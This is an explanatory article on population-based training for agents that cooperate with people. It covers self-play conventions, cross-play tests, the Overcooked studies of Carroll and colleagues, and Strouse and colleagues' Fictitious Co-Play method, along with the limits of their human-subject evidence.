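# Population-based training for agents that cooperate with people, and whether it removes the need to model the partner

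## Self-play, populations of partners and the problem of an unknown partner

Population-based training is a family of methods for preparing an artificial agent to work with partners it has never met. The agent learns a task alongside many varied agents, in the hope that this practice will carry over to new partners, especially people. Most of the research uses small cooperative video games in which two players share one score. The methods are a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to earn more reward.

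Researchers turned to populations because of a weakness in self-play, the older and simpler way to train an agent for a two-player game. In self-play, the agent practises with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as finding the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, J, when the two play together. If both players use the same policy A, that reward is J(A, A), which does not measure how well A plays with any other partner. Self-play was enough to produce superhuman players of chess, Go and poker.

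### Zero-sum and common-payoff games

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes that all optimal policies in such games are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. It does not matter which of them self-play finds. An opponent who plays badly only makes the game easier.

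*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show how this changes when the players are on the same side. In each tree the AI goes left or right, and then the person goes left or right. In the zero-sum tree the person tries to minimize the AI's payoff. The AI goes right, because a person who plays well will then go left and leave it with 3, which is more than it could be sure of getting by going left. If the person makes a mistake and goes right, the AI gets 7.

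In the other tree both players receive the same payoff, so both want the largest one, the 8 on the left branch. The AI goes left and relies on the person to choose the move that leads to 8. The person makes the wrong turn, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. In the zero-sum game the AI was guaranteed at least 3 because it had planned for the most damaging reply. Here 8 was the most it could get, which depended on the partner, and it had no plan for a partner who did something else.

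### Conventions and cross-play

This can happen even when the partner makes no mistake. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they bump into each other. A convention, such as keeping right, is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both people use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the rest of the world settles them.

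Self-play settles these conventions by chance. An agent that trains in the corridor with its own copies will drift towards one side, depending on the random numbers at the start of training, and then pass its copies every time. Treutlein and colleagues give the same example with robots that swerve to avoid collisions. Two robots from separate training runs crash half the time when paired, although each has learned a good policy. Conventions get stranger in richer games. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards. These agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

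Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point if both players pull the same one, the tenth is worth 0.9, and a mismatch is worth nothing. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with a copy of itself. With an agent from another run it averages about 0.11, because two runs agree on a lever one time in nine. Strangers would do much better to pull the 0.9 lever, but self-play doesn't learn this because another lever is always worth more with a copy. Hu and colleagues' variant, other-play, learns to pull the 0.9 lever because it shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers during training, so that a convention of pulling any particular one of them stops working.

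A population of self-play partners would not teach an agent to pull the 0.9 lever either. Each partner pulls one of the other nine, so an agent that pulled the 0.9 lever would earn nothing. Treutlein and colleagues observe that the best response to such a population (the policy that earns the most with it on average) is to pick among the nine at random. An agent can learn from a population only the conventions that its members use, so a large number of partners alone may not make the agent robust.

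The standard way to detect private conventions is cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. Researchers train the same algorithm several times from different random starting points, or seeds, and record the results in a grid. The entry in row i and column j is J(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), the reward that agent i earns with agent j. The diagonal entries are self-play scores and the others are cross-play scores. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the average of the diagonal entries minus the average of the others. In the corridor, with 1 point for passing, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the lever game it is about 0.89.

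Pairing two runs of the same program is a slightly artificial test of play with strangers, since engineers at two companies would each write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters. They wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers, trained each from 8 seeds on the cooperative game Yokai, and dropped the 11 versions that played poorly even with themselves. Partners from the same version scored 4.89 on average and partners from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the error. The usual shortcut of pairing runs of one program therefore looks sound for this algorithm and this game.

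Cross-play still pairs one machine with another. A person may be slower or less skilled than any agent in the grid, or may still be learning the game. The wider task of cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no practice beforehand, is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues used the term narrowly, for partners whose designers have agreed on a learning algorithm. Researchers who run studies with people cannot assume such an agreement, and they use the term for any unfamiliar partner.

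### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the evidence about how population-trained agents cooperate with people comes from one small environment, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that over 700 papers have used it to study zero-shot coordination.

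Two chefs in a kitchen made of square tiles have to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, scoop it onto a plate, and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, and they try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. At every step a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on the tile in front. Later studies have changed the ingredients and the length of a game, so raw scores from different papers often can't be compared directly.

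The coordination problem appears as soon as both chefs could do the same job. Carroll and colleagues describe a situation in which a cooked soup is ready to serve and a second pot still needs an onion. The person is near the plates but better placed to supply the onion, so the best plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the AI to serve the soup. But the person seems to be going for a plate. An AI that models its partner as optimal predicts that the person will turn round, so it keeps walking towards a plate too, and nobody brings the onion.

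The five standard layouts bring out different versions of this. In Cramped Room, the chefs easily collide because there is so little space. Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef a side of the kitchen that suits some jobs better than others, and tests whether they divide the work accordingly. In Coordination Ring, both chefs have to circulate around a central counter, and as in the corridor, they get in each other's way if one goes clockwise and the other does not. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can produce a soup alone, so they must pass things to each other. Counter Circuit has a longer loop, and the chefs can pass onions across the middle counter instead of carrying them all the way round, a strategy that is easy to miss.

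Testing with people is slow and costs money, so researchers often use a human proxy as the agent's partner. They record people playing with people and fit a neural network to the recordings, a method called behaviour cloning. The network takes a description of the kitchen at one moment and outputs a probability for each of the six actions, and supervised learning raises the probability of the action the person actually took. The resulting model can serve as a test partner or a training partner, and Carroll and colleagues cloned separate models for the two roles from different sets of games. A clone does not learn as it plays, whereas Carroll and colleagues saw participants learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them. A good score with a proxy is therefore weaker evidence than a good score with people, and an agent may score well with a proxy but badly with people, or the reverse.

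### Two things called population-based training

The phrase "population-based training" began as the name of a tuning method. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* to automate the search for good hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that ordinary training does not adjust. Their algorithm trains many networks in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, and periodically compares their scores. A network that scores worse than others copies the weights and hyperparameters of a better one ("exploit"), changes the hyperparameters slightly at random ("explore"), and continues training. The networks don't have to interact, and the paper applies the same method to machine translation and image generation, which involve no partner.

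The other meaning refers to the partners an agent plays with during training. In a co-trained population, several agents learn together by playing with one another. With a frozen partner population, researchers first train a set of partners, stop their learning, and then train one new agent, the cooperator, to play with all of them.

The meanings are easy to confuse because a co-trained population can also use the evolutionary procedure. In the 2019 Overcooked study, for example, three agents trained in pairs, and an altered copy of a better agent regularly replaced the worst one. Later papers also use the labels inconsistently. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call co-training "population play". Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, use that phrase for training against frozen partners, which Zhang and colleagues call "population-based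 training". When reading these papers, it is most useful to check whether the partners keep learning.

Agents that train together share every reward, so each gains by moving towards the others' conventions. Strouse and colleagues argue that the members of such a population therefore come to play in much the same way, and that the resulting agents are not very different from those produced by self-play. Copying the winners presumably makes this worse, since each copy overwrites a member that might have played differently. Partners that trained separately and then stopped learning cannot converge in this way. One may have settled on moving clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the cooperator has to cope with both.

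### Capture the Flag and StarCraft

Two successes at DeepMind made training in populations look promising for agents that work with people. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. The agents played with and against one another on randomly generated maps, with matchmaking that favoured players of similar skill. During training, the 2017 procedure replaced weak agents with mutated versions of better ones.

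The agents then played with and against people on maps that were new to both. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then they had a 5% chance of winning. The researchers took this as a sign that their agents could cooperate with teammates they had never seen. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the account DeepMind published a year later, describes a tournament with 40 human players, who rated the agents as more collaborative than the other humans.

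That is encouraging but thin evidence of coordination. Two equal teams of agents would each win about half of their decided games, so replacing one agent with a person removed nearly all of a team's chance of winning. The figures do not show how much of the drop came from the person's weaker play and how much from poor teamwork. Carroll and colleagues raised the opposite worry about the successes, that a mixed team may do well because the AI is individually so good. An agent that tags opponents with 80% accuracy, compared with 48% for humans, helps its team even if it ignores its teammates. The 2018 paper also lists the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as one of its limitations.

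The other precedent came from StarCraft II, a strategy game about building and commanding armies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain that strategies in the game can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In plain self-play, an agent plays only its latest self, so it may go round this cycle without improving. Their agent, AlphaStar, instead trained in a league against opponents that included saved copies of earlier agents and "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated humans.

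AlphaStar had opponents but no partner, so it is a precedent for robustness and not for cooperation. The league addressed the problem of strategies that beat one another in a circle. Cooperative games have a different problem. An agent in StarCraft may find a style of play that holds up against every opponent in the league, whereas no fixed choice of side in the corridor works with both kinds of walker. AlphaStar also relied on human data. Its agents began by imitating recorded human games, and later training penalised them for straying from what they had learned there. Still, practising against saved copies carried over easily to cooperative games, and Strouse and colleagues say they took their inspiration from competitive games.

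### The population objective and two claims about it

Training against frozen partners has a simple objective. Call the cooperator C and the partners P₁ to P_K. Teiletche and colleagues write the quantity that C should maximise as the mean

(1/K) × [J(C, P₁) + J(C, P₂) + … + J(C, P_K)].

Here only C changes, and its partner stays fixed. In self-play (J(A, A)), a change in the agent's habits also changes its partner's, so the two can develop a private convention.

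The objective is an average over partners, so a cooperator can score well while failing with some of them. Suppose seven of ten partners in the corridor keep right and three keep left. A cooperator that always keeps right scores 0.7 and bumps into the same three partners every time. One that watches which way the partner leans and matches it could score close to 1. If the cooperator has to step before it sees anything, 0.7 is the best it can do. Some researchers adjust for the failures that an average can hide. Teiletche and colleagues, for example, pick partners more often in training if the cooperator does badly with them, and report the score with the worst test partner alongside the mean.

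Some people claim that training with a population of partners makes an agent robust to people. They argue that the more ways of playing the agent has met, the more likely it is that a new person will play in one of those ways or a similar one. But the training objective includes only partners in the population, so the agent's robustness to people depends on whether those partners vary in the ways that people do. For example, training with a thousand partners that all go clockwise would not help the agent cooperate with a person who goes counterclockwise.

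A further claim is that robustness makes a partner model unnecessary. A partner model is whatever an agent uses to predict what its partner will do, whether that is a separate component or information in its memory. The argument is that a policy that already does well with everyone has no need for such predictions. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) appears to support this, since it describes the methods as training the agent's own policy rather than an explicit, reusable model of the current partner's abilities. But an agent with memory may keep track of its partner even if none of its components is called a partner model.

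Researchers disagree about what training produces in practice. Strouse and colleagues expect the cooperator to learn to adapt to its partners, since they are frozen and will not adapt to it. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), training often produces a static generalist, a policy that does tolerably with many partners without changing its behaviour to suit any of them. To adapt, a policy must learn several strategies and remember enough about its partner to choose among them, and training can easily get stuck on one passable strategy before that happens.

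A partner model is also different from a model of people that researchers use during training. Carroll and colleagues train an agent with a behaviour-cloned partner, which gives it a more human-like partner to practise with, but the finished agent may still make no prediction about the particular person it is playing with. Strouse and colleagues set out to train agents without recordings of people, and their method could succeed at that even if the agent still had to work out who it was playing with. The average score does not always show whether an agent is adapting to its partner. If every partner in the corridor keeps right, an agent that always keeps right scores as well as one that watches its partner and matches.

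## The 2019 Overcooked experiment: a co-trained population fails much as self-play does

Carroll and colleagues used the Overcooked environment they built to test whether training in a population prepares an agent for human partners. They thought it might, since an agent that has to play well with several others should depend less on the habits of any one of them. But their co-trained agents failed much as self-play agents did, scoring very well with each other and poorly with a model of human play. An agent trained with a different model of human play did significantly better with people than either the co-trained or the self-play agents.

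### The agents and their training partners

The researchers trained separate agents for each of the five layouts. The self-play and co-trained agents used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy through many small changes. In each round of co-training, every pair of the three agents played together, and each member of a pair learned in turn while the other stayed fixed. The copy that then replaced the worst agent could differ from its original in six training settings, such as the learning rate. Each setting had a one-in-three chance of changing, usually by a factor of 0.75 or 1.25. Although each agent's learning paused at times, it soon resumed, so the partner population was not frozen.

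Another agent, called human-aware, trained with a behaviour-cloned partner. It treated the clone as part of the environment, like a pot that takes 20 steps to cook. In most layouts, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start let it earn the reward and never learned to play well. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the self-play partner with the clone. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where neither chef can earn anything alone.

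The experiment also included a coupled planner, which needed no training. It works out a near-optimal joint plan for both chefs, carries out the first step of its own half, and plans again after seeing what its partner did. It can therefore recover when the partner does something unexpected, but each new plan still assumes that the partner will do its half perfectly.

The human data came from pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could earn alone, which left 12 to 17 long games per layout. They split these at random into two sets, one for the human-aware agent's training partner and one for the human proxy, so the human-aware agent never practised with the model it was later tested with.

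The researchers trained five versions of each clone and chose one of each by hand. They made the proxy a slightly better player than the training clone because they expected a model of people to be somewhat worse than the people themselves. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so a rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. In three layouts most of the clones played about as well as an average person, but in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they were much worse.

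The training clone and the proxy learned from separate data, but the data came from the same pool of players. Both clones also had the same type of network, the same description of the kitchen and the same rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues accept that the training clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person, so the simulated test favoured the human-aware agent.

### Scores with the human proxy

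Each simulated game lasted 400 time steps. The researchers averaged the reward over 100 games and reported the variation across five seeds. They also swapped the starting positions, which mattered most in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the two chefs have different jobs.

Self-play and co-trained agents did very well with partners of their own kind, but their scores fell steeply with the proxy. They struggled even to match the training clone, which imitated people and had never learned to earn reward. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy than either the self-play or the co-trained agents.

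A low score with the proxy may reflect the proxy's weakness rather than failed coordination, because the proxy plays less well than a trained agent and so limits what any team that includes it can earn. To find out how much, the researchers trained one more agent with the proxy itself and called its score the "gold standard". This score was lower than that of two self-play agents together. But the self-play and co-trained agents fell well short of the gold standard too, so they were missing rewards that another agent could earn with the same partner. The human-aware agent came closer, and Carroll and colleagues attribute its remaining shortfall to the differences between the two clones.

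From one of the starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, however, an agent paired with the proxy outscored two self-play agents, so the self-play score is not always an upper limit. The paper suggests that the proxy's role there was hard to learn by reinforcement learning, and that the proxy had learned it by imitating people.

### Scores with people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one type of partner: a self-play agent, a co-trained agent or the human-aware agent. The study therefore compared scores between different groups of people (a between-subjects design), with 20 people in each group if the groups were equal.

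The type of agent significantly affected the reward, F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01. The human-aware agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the co-trained agent (p < .01). It was clearly ahead in only three of the five layouts, and roughly level with the better of the other two agents in the rest. In some cases, a person and the human-aware agent scored significantly more than two people together.

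"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" suggests that the differences between layouts depended on the quality of the clones and of the reinforcement learning. Both were good in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of a person, so training with it did not prepare the human-aware agent well for real people.

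The evidence from people is weaker than these p-values suggest. The F test has 224 error degrees of freedom, far too many for an analysis of 60 people, so it must have treated each game as a separate observation. Games played by the same person are not independent, and treating them as if they were usually makes p-values too small. The researchers also excluded 41 games after inspecting the recordings, mainly because the participants were not trying to cooperate. Some just watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games included, the human-aware agent still did significantly better than the co-trained agent (p < .01), but its advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = .06). The paper also reports p < .01 for the overall difference in this larger set, but its F statistic, F(2, 250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p of about .02.

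A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that in the submitted version the error bars were clearly separated in only two layouts. Another worried that people had always played the layouts in the same order and might have improved with practice. All three groups had the same order, so this should not favour one agent over another, but it makes the layouts harder to compare.

The comparison between the proxy and people is also imperfect, because the researchers found better training settings after the user study and updated the simulations without repeating the study with people. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore come from changes in the agents. Carroll and colleagues also report no test of the co-trained agents against the self-play agents. The study supports the conclusion that both did worse than the human-aware agent, and the evidence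 is stronger for the co-trained population because that result holds even when the excluded games are included.

### How the agents failed

Carroll and colleagues describe several failures in both the simulations and the games with people, and they present their explanations as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, while people use both. An agent would wait for the person to serve the soup from the top pot when the person had gone to fill the bottom one. The human-aware agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

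In Coordination Ring, the self-play and co-trained agents usually expected traffic to go around the ring in one direction for each part of the task. People had no such preference. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave up. The human-aware agent was more flexible when carrying onions and tended to adapt to the person's route. But when taking a plate to a finished soup, it kept to the shorter route even if someone was in the way.

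An agent could be just as inflexible about a single step. After picking up a soup in Cramped Room, the self-play and co-trained agents always went right and then down to deliver it, even when a person blocked their path by standing in the top right corner. Going down first would also have worked. The paper reports that the two methods led to similar types of failure, although the specific failures differed. One would expect this if each training run had settled on its own conventions.

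Strouse and colleagues later measured the preference for one pot in their own version of the game, on a scale from 0 (equal use of both pots) to 1 (use of only one). People scored 0.14. The self-play and co-trained agents strongly preferred one pot, as observed earlier, but so did an agent trained with a cloned human. Practice with a clone therefore does not reliably teach an agent to use both pots, at least when the clone is built from the smaller set of human games that Strouse and colleagues used.

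People could often work around these habits. In Cramped Room, participants learned which way the agent would carry the soup and kept out of its way. Carroll and colleagues think such adjustments are one reason the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy, which cannot learn during a game. The adjustments helped the other agents more because the human-aware agent needed less accommodation. An agent's score with a person can therefore depend a good deal on how the person adjusts to it.

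The researchers also measured how well each trained policy would have predicted the actions of the people in the study. They scored predictions by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a policy gave to the action a person chose, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly among the six actions scores about 1.8. A policy that was sure of the wrong action would score far worse, so the researchers set a minimum probability of 0.001, which caps the penalty for one action at about 6.9. Even with this cap, the self-play and co-trained policies were poor predictors, while the clones were decent ones.

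Carroll and colleagues conclude that the self-play and co-trained agents were "effectively using a bad model of the human". The agents had learned which actions succeed when the partner behaves as they do, and this works like a prediction that the partner will keep behaving that way. The phrase does not mean that the agents contained a component that predicted people.

### Why agents that train together become alike

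The corridor example shows how co-training removes the differences between agents. Three agents each score 1 for passing another agent and 0 for colliding. Two keep right and one keeps left. The two that keep right pass each other but collide with the third, so each averages 0.5, and either would still average 0.5 if it alone switched to the left. The third collides with both and averages 0, but would average 1 if it switched. Only the third agent gains by switching, and once it does, all three keep right. After that, any agent that alone switches to the left drops from 1 to 0.

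The evolutionary step tends to have the same effect, because it replaces the agent on the left, which has the lowest score, with a copy of another agent. The random changes in Jaderberg and colleagues' procedure apply to settings such as the learning rate, which affect how the copy learns but not which side of the corridor it starts on.

Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pick Your Battles* that agents that all train against one another may develop in similar ways, because each has the same objective of doing well against the same group. They trained 15 agents on a small competitive game with three winning strategies. When each agent played all the others, some moved through the range of strategies together, whereas agents that played only against themselves developed independently. The experiment did not involve cooperation, but the pull towards sameness should be stronger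 in a game with a shared score. A competitive game can reward an agent for being different. If everyone in a population plays rock, for example, the first to play paper wins every game. With a shared score, an agent that departs from the common habit usually lowers its own reward.

Carroll and colleagues did not measure how alike their three agents were, so this explanation of their result is an inference. Strouse and colleagues suspect that diversity collapsed because the population was so small. They cite a warning from the 2017 paper on the tuning method that populations of ten or fewer can give poorer results. Their own co-trained population had 32 members, paired at random, and did significantly better than self-play. When playing with people, it did not differ significantly in deliveries from an agent trained with a model that imitates human play, but participants preferred the second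 agent as a partner (p = .003).

So the 2019 result does not show that every co-trained population is as bad as self-play. It is unclear how much the larger population helped, because Strouse and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm, the agents' view of the kitchen and the evolutionary step. Their main method used frozen partners instead of co-trained ones. Extra members help only if they differ. In later tests by Teiletche and colleagues, cooperators became more robust as distinct partners replaced copies in a pool of fixed size. Carroll and colleagues had proposed adding variety by putting several human models into the population. They argued that no single model would have to be accurate, so long as the models together covered the range of what people do.

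### Noise as a rival explanation

The human-aware agent may have done better simply because its training covered many more situations, since a clone of a person acts more randomly than a finished self-play agent. A neural network can behave badly in situations it wasn't trained on. If that was the main problem with self-play, any erratic partner might have been as useful as the clone. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility and give two reasons to doubt it.

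Their first reason is that population training should also make an agent more robust, yet the co-trained agents had the same trouble. This is not very convincing, because three agents that have become similar will not lead one another into many more situations than a single agent would meet by itself.

The coupled planner is better evidence because it calculates a new plan from any state, so no situation is unfamiliar to it. It still scored far lower with the proxy than with a copy of itself, and far lower than a planner could score with an exact model of the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because the planner planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible and the proxy was much slower. A wrong assumption about the partner is therefore enough to spoil cooperation. But the planner ran on only two layouts, and its failure does not show how much of the neural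 networks' trouble had the same cause.

A more direct test would train an agent with a partner that is noisy but not modelled on people. One reviewer credits Carroll and colleagues with comparing their method with "noisy optimality", the assumption that a person usually chooses the best action and sometimes errs. The published paper omits that comparison. Carroll and colleagues accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They suggested training one agent on many different kitchens, where a habit that depends on one layout would help little. Zhang and colleagues have since combined varied kitchens with varied partners.

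The experiment with planners also shows the danger of relying on a wrong partner model. The researchers paired the proxy with a second planner that used the training clone as its partner model. This planner did much worse than the one that had an exact model of the proxy. To keep the calculation manageable, both the planner and the proxy always chose the same action in a given situation, and they often got stuck for the rest of the game in a loop that earned little or nothing.

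The human-aware agent had learned from the same clone and did well with the same proxy. It had practised with the clone's full range of probable actions, which may have made it less sensitive to any one wrong prediction. The planner treated the clone's most likely action as certain. To improve the human models, Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the model on those games, so that it learns what people do in the situations this agent creates. They also suggest building assumptions about how people reason about one another into the models.

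### Agents without memory

None of the trained agents in the study had a memory. Their networks received a set of grids describing the current state of the kitchen, including each chef's position and direction. If the same scene came up twice, an agent chose among its actions with the same probabilities, whatever its partner had done in between.

This limits what "more adaptive" can mean as a description of the human-aware agent. The agent could see that a person was standing by the bottom pot and go to the top one, but it could not remember that this person had gone clockwise five times and expect the same on the sixth. It gained its advantage by training with a better partner, without working out what sort of person it was playing with.

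Carroll and colleagues suggested that later agents should adapt to their partners during play. An agent might hold several models of different people, decide during the game which one fits best, and plan accordingly. Or it might learn a policy that adjusts quickly to each new person. They also proposed networks with memory for playing with people who are still learning the game.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested a quickly adjusting policy in a version of the lever game. Each partner repeatedly pulled five levers in its own fixed order. The agent trained with 60 such partners and then played 50 turns with each of 60 new ones, scoring 1 point whenever both pulled the same lever. Someone who knew the partner's order would score 50, and random choices would score 10 on average.

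A network with memory that received its own last action and last reward scored 35.03, and its chance of matching its partner rose as the game went on. Networks with memory but no information about the reward did worse than chance. In this game the agent cannot see which lever its partner pulls, so it can learn whether they matched only from the reward. An agent in Overcooked can watch its partner, so it may depend less on the reward.

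Memory also helps little if training never gives the agent a reason to tell partners apart. Strouse and colleagues gave all their agents memory, along with their last action and reward, and their self-play agents still did badly with people. A self-play agent trains only with its current self, so it gains nothing from remembering whether its partner prefers to go clockwise. Charakorn and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning did not readily produce a diverse set of partners, so they had to write theirs by hand.

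## Fictitious Co-Play: training against frozen partners of different skill

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained an agent without any model of a person, and it worked better with people than an agent trained with a clone of human play. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains self-play agents separately, saves partly trained versions of each, and then trains one cooperator with all of them. The name comes from fictitious self-play, in which agents for competitive games practise against their own past versions to avoid cycling through strategies.

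### How the method works

In the first stage, Strouse and colleagues create the partners by training 32 agents through self-play, changing only the random seed that sets each neural network's starting values. They train each agent for a billion steps and save a copy, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps. From each agent's 100 or so checkpoints, they keep three: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the one whose reward is closest to half the finished agent's. This gives a population of 96 partners. The unfinished versions need no extra training because every agent passes through them as it trains.

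In the second stage, a new agent, the cooperator, trains for another billion steps with these partners, which stay frozen throughout. It gets a randomly chosen partner for each game, so about a third of its practice is with partners that act more or less at random.

The seeds are meant to supply different conventions, such as going clockwise or counterclockwise in Coordination Ring, and the checkpoints different levels of skill, so that the cooperator is ready for people still learning the game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the same explanation. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which uses a smaller population built from eight self-play agents, mentions only the levels of skill.

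A made-up example shows how weak partners can change what the cooperator learns. Suppose fully trained partners always fill the pots. A cooperator that only serves soup might deliver 12 soups with a fully trained partner, 6 with a half-trained one and none with an untrained one. Another cooperator looks at the pots and fills them itself if nobody else has, and it delivers 10, 9 and 8 soups with the same partners. If all the partners are fully trained, training favours the specialist, by 12 soups to 10. If the three levels of skill are equally common, training favours the second cooperator, which averages 9 soups to the specialist's 6. The second cooperator doesn't have to judge how skilled its partner is, because it only has to look at the pots.

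Freezing the partners means that only the cooperator can adapt. If two learning agents keep colliding, either can change course. A frozen partner that goes clockwise will always go clockwise, so the cooperator can earn more with that partner only by changing its own behaviour. It also has to keep the reward it earns with partners that go the other way. Strouse and colleagues argue that this training prepares the cooperator to follow a person's lead. However, the cooperator never practises with a partner that learns about it during a game, as people do.

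### Tests with other agents

Strouse and colleagues compared their cooperator with three other agents: one trained by self-play, one from a co-trained population of 32, and one trained with a behaviour-cloned partner, as the human-aware agent of 2019 was. All four used the same type of network and learning algorithm, so they differed only in their training partners.

The researchers tested each agent with three groups of partners it had not trained with: a human proxy, a set of untrained agents, and 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, network and amount of training. Games lasted 540 steps, and the score was the number of soups delivered, averaged over the five layouts. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest with every group. With the human proxy, it beat even the clone-trained agent, which had trained with a very similar model.

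The researchers then tested the contribution of the past checkpoints by training some cooperators without them. They also varied the partners' networks, making some much narrower and removing the memory from others. The table gives the mean number of soups.

| Test partner | Full method | Without past checkpoints | Full method plus varied networks | Varied networks, no past checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
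| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 60 self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the past checkpoints, the cooperator still trained with 32 frozen partners from different seeds, but its score with the proxy fell by more than half, and with untrained partners it delivered about one soup per game. Varying the partners' network architectures recovered part of the loss but added nothing when the checkpoints were included. Narrow networks without memory may have been weaker players, in which case they would have supplied some of the same variation in skill.

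The number of seeds mattered less. With all three checkpoints of each agent, the score with the proxy rose from 8.4 soups for 4 seeds to 10.6 for 32, but only to 10.8 for 128. Training with 4 seeds and their checkpoints (12 partners) worked much better than training with 32 finished agents alone.

Strouse and colleagues chose 32 seeds because of these scores. The proxy is a clone of human play, so recordings of people helped them choose the population size, although they did not use the recordings to train the cooperator.

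### The study with 114 people

The researchers recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. After a tutorial and a solo practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each layout, with layouts and partners in random order. Everyone played with every type of agent, including the one trained without past checkpoints, so the study could compare how the same people did with different partners (a within-participants design). People earned a bonus of 10 cents for each soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which equals a little over three soups per game across all the agents.

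Human-agent teams delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the self-play, co-trained or clone-trained agent (p < .001 for each comparison), and did at least as well with it in every layout. The analysis allowed for differences between participants, so it is more trustworthy than the 2019 analysis, which seems to have treated all the games as independent. The comparison with co-training is less reliable than the others because all the co-trained agents came from a single population.

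The past checkpoints mattered as much with people as they had in simulation. The test statistics even suggest that an agent trained only with finished partners did worse with people than a co-trained one. The full method's lead gave t = 14.4 over the finished-only agent, 12.3 over the self-play agent and 8.2 over the co-trained agent. Each agent played about 456 games, so a larger t should mean a larger lead relative to the variation in scores, though the figures come from two separate analyses and are only roughly comparable. They provide no evidence that freezing 32 separately trained experts is enough to fix the failures of self-play.

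After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. On average they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the scores. The p-value was below .001 against the self-play agent, .003 against the finished-only agent, .011 against the co-trained agent and .047 against the clone-trained agent. The last result is marginal, and the paper describes a correction for multiple comparisons only for the deliveries. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, people sometimes preferred a different agent.

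Strouse and colleagues also found that the Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35% of time steps, and that it moved more than any other agent in every layout except Forced Coordination. They take this as a sign that it collided less with people and coordinated its movements better. They note that people rarely move, and that Fictitious Co-Play and clone-trained agents meet such partners in training, while self-play and co-trained agents seldom do. But an agent that does more of the work will also move more, so the figure may partly measure effort.

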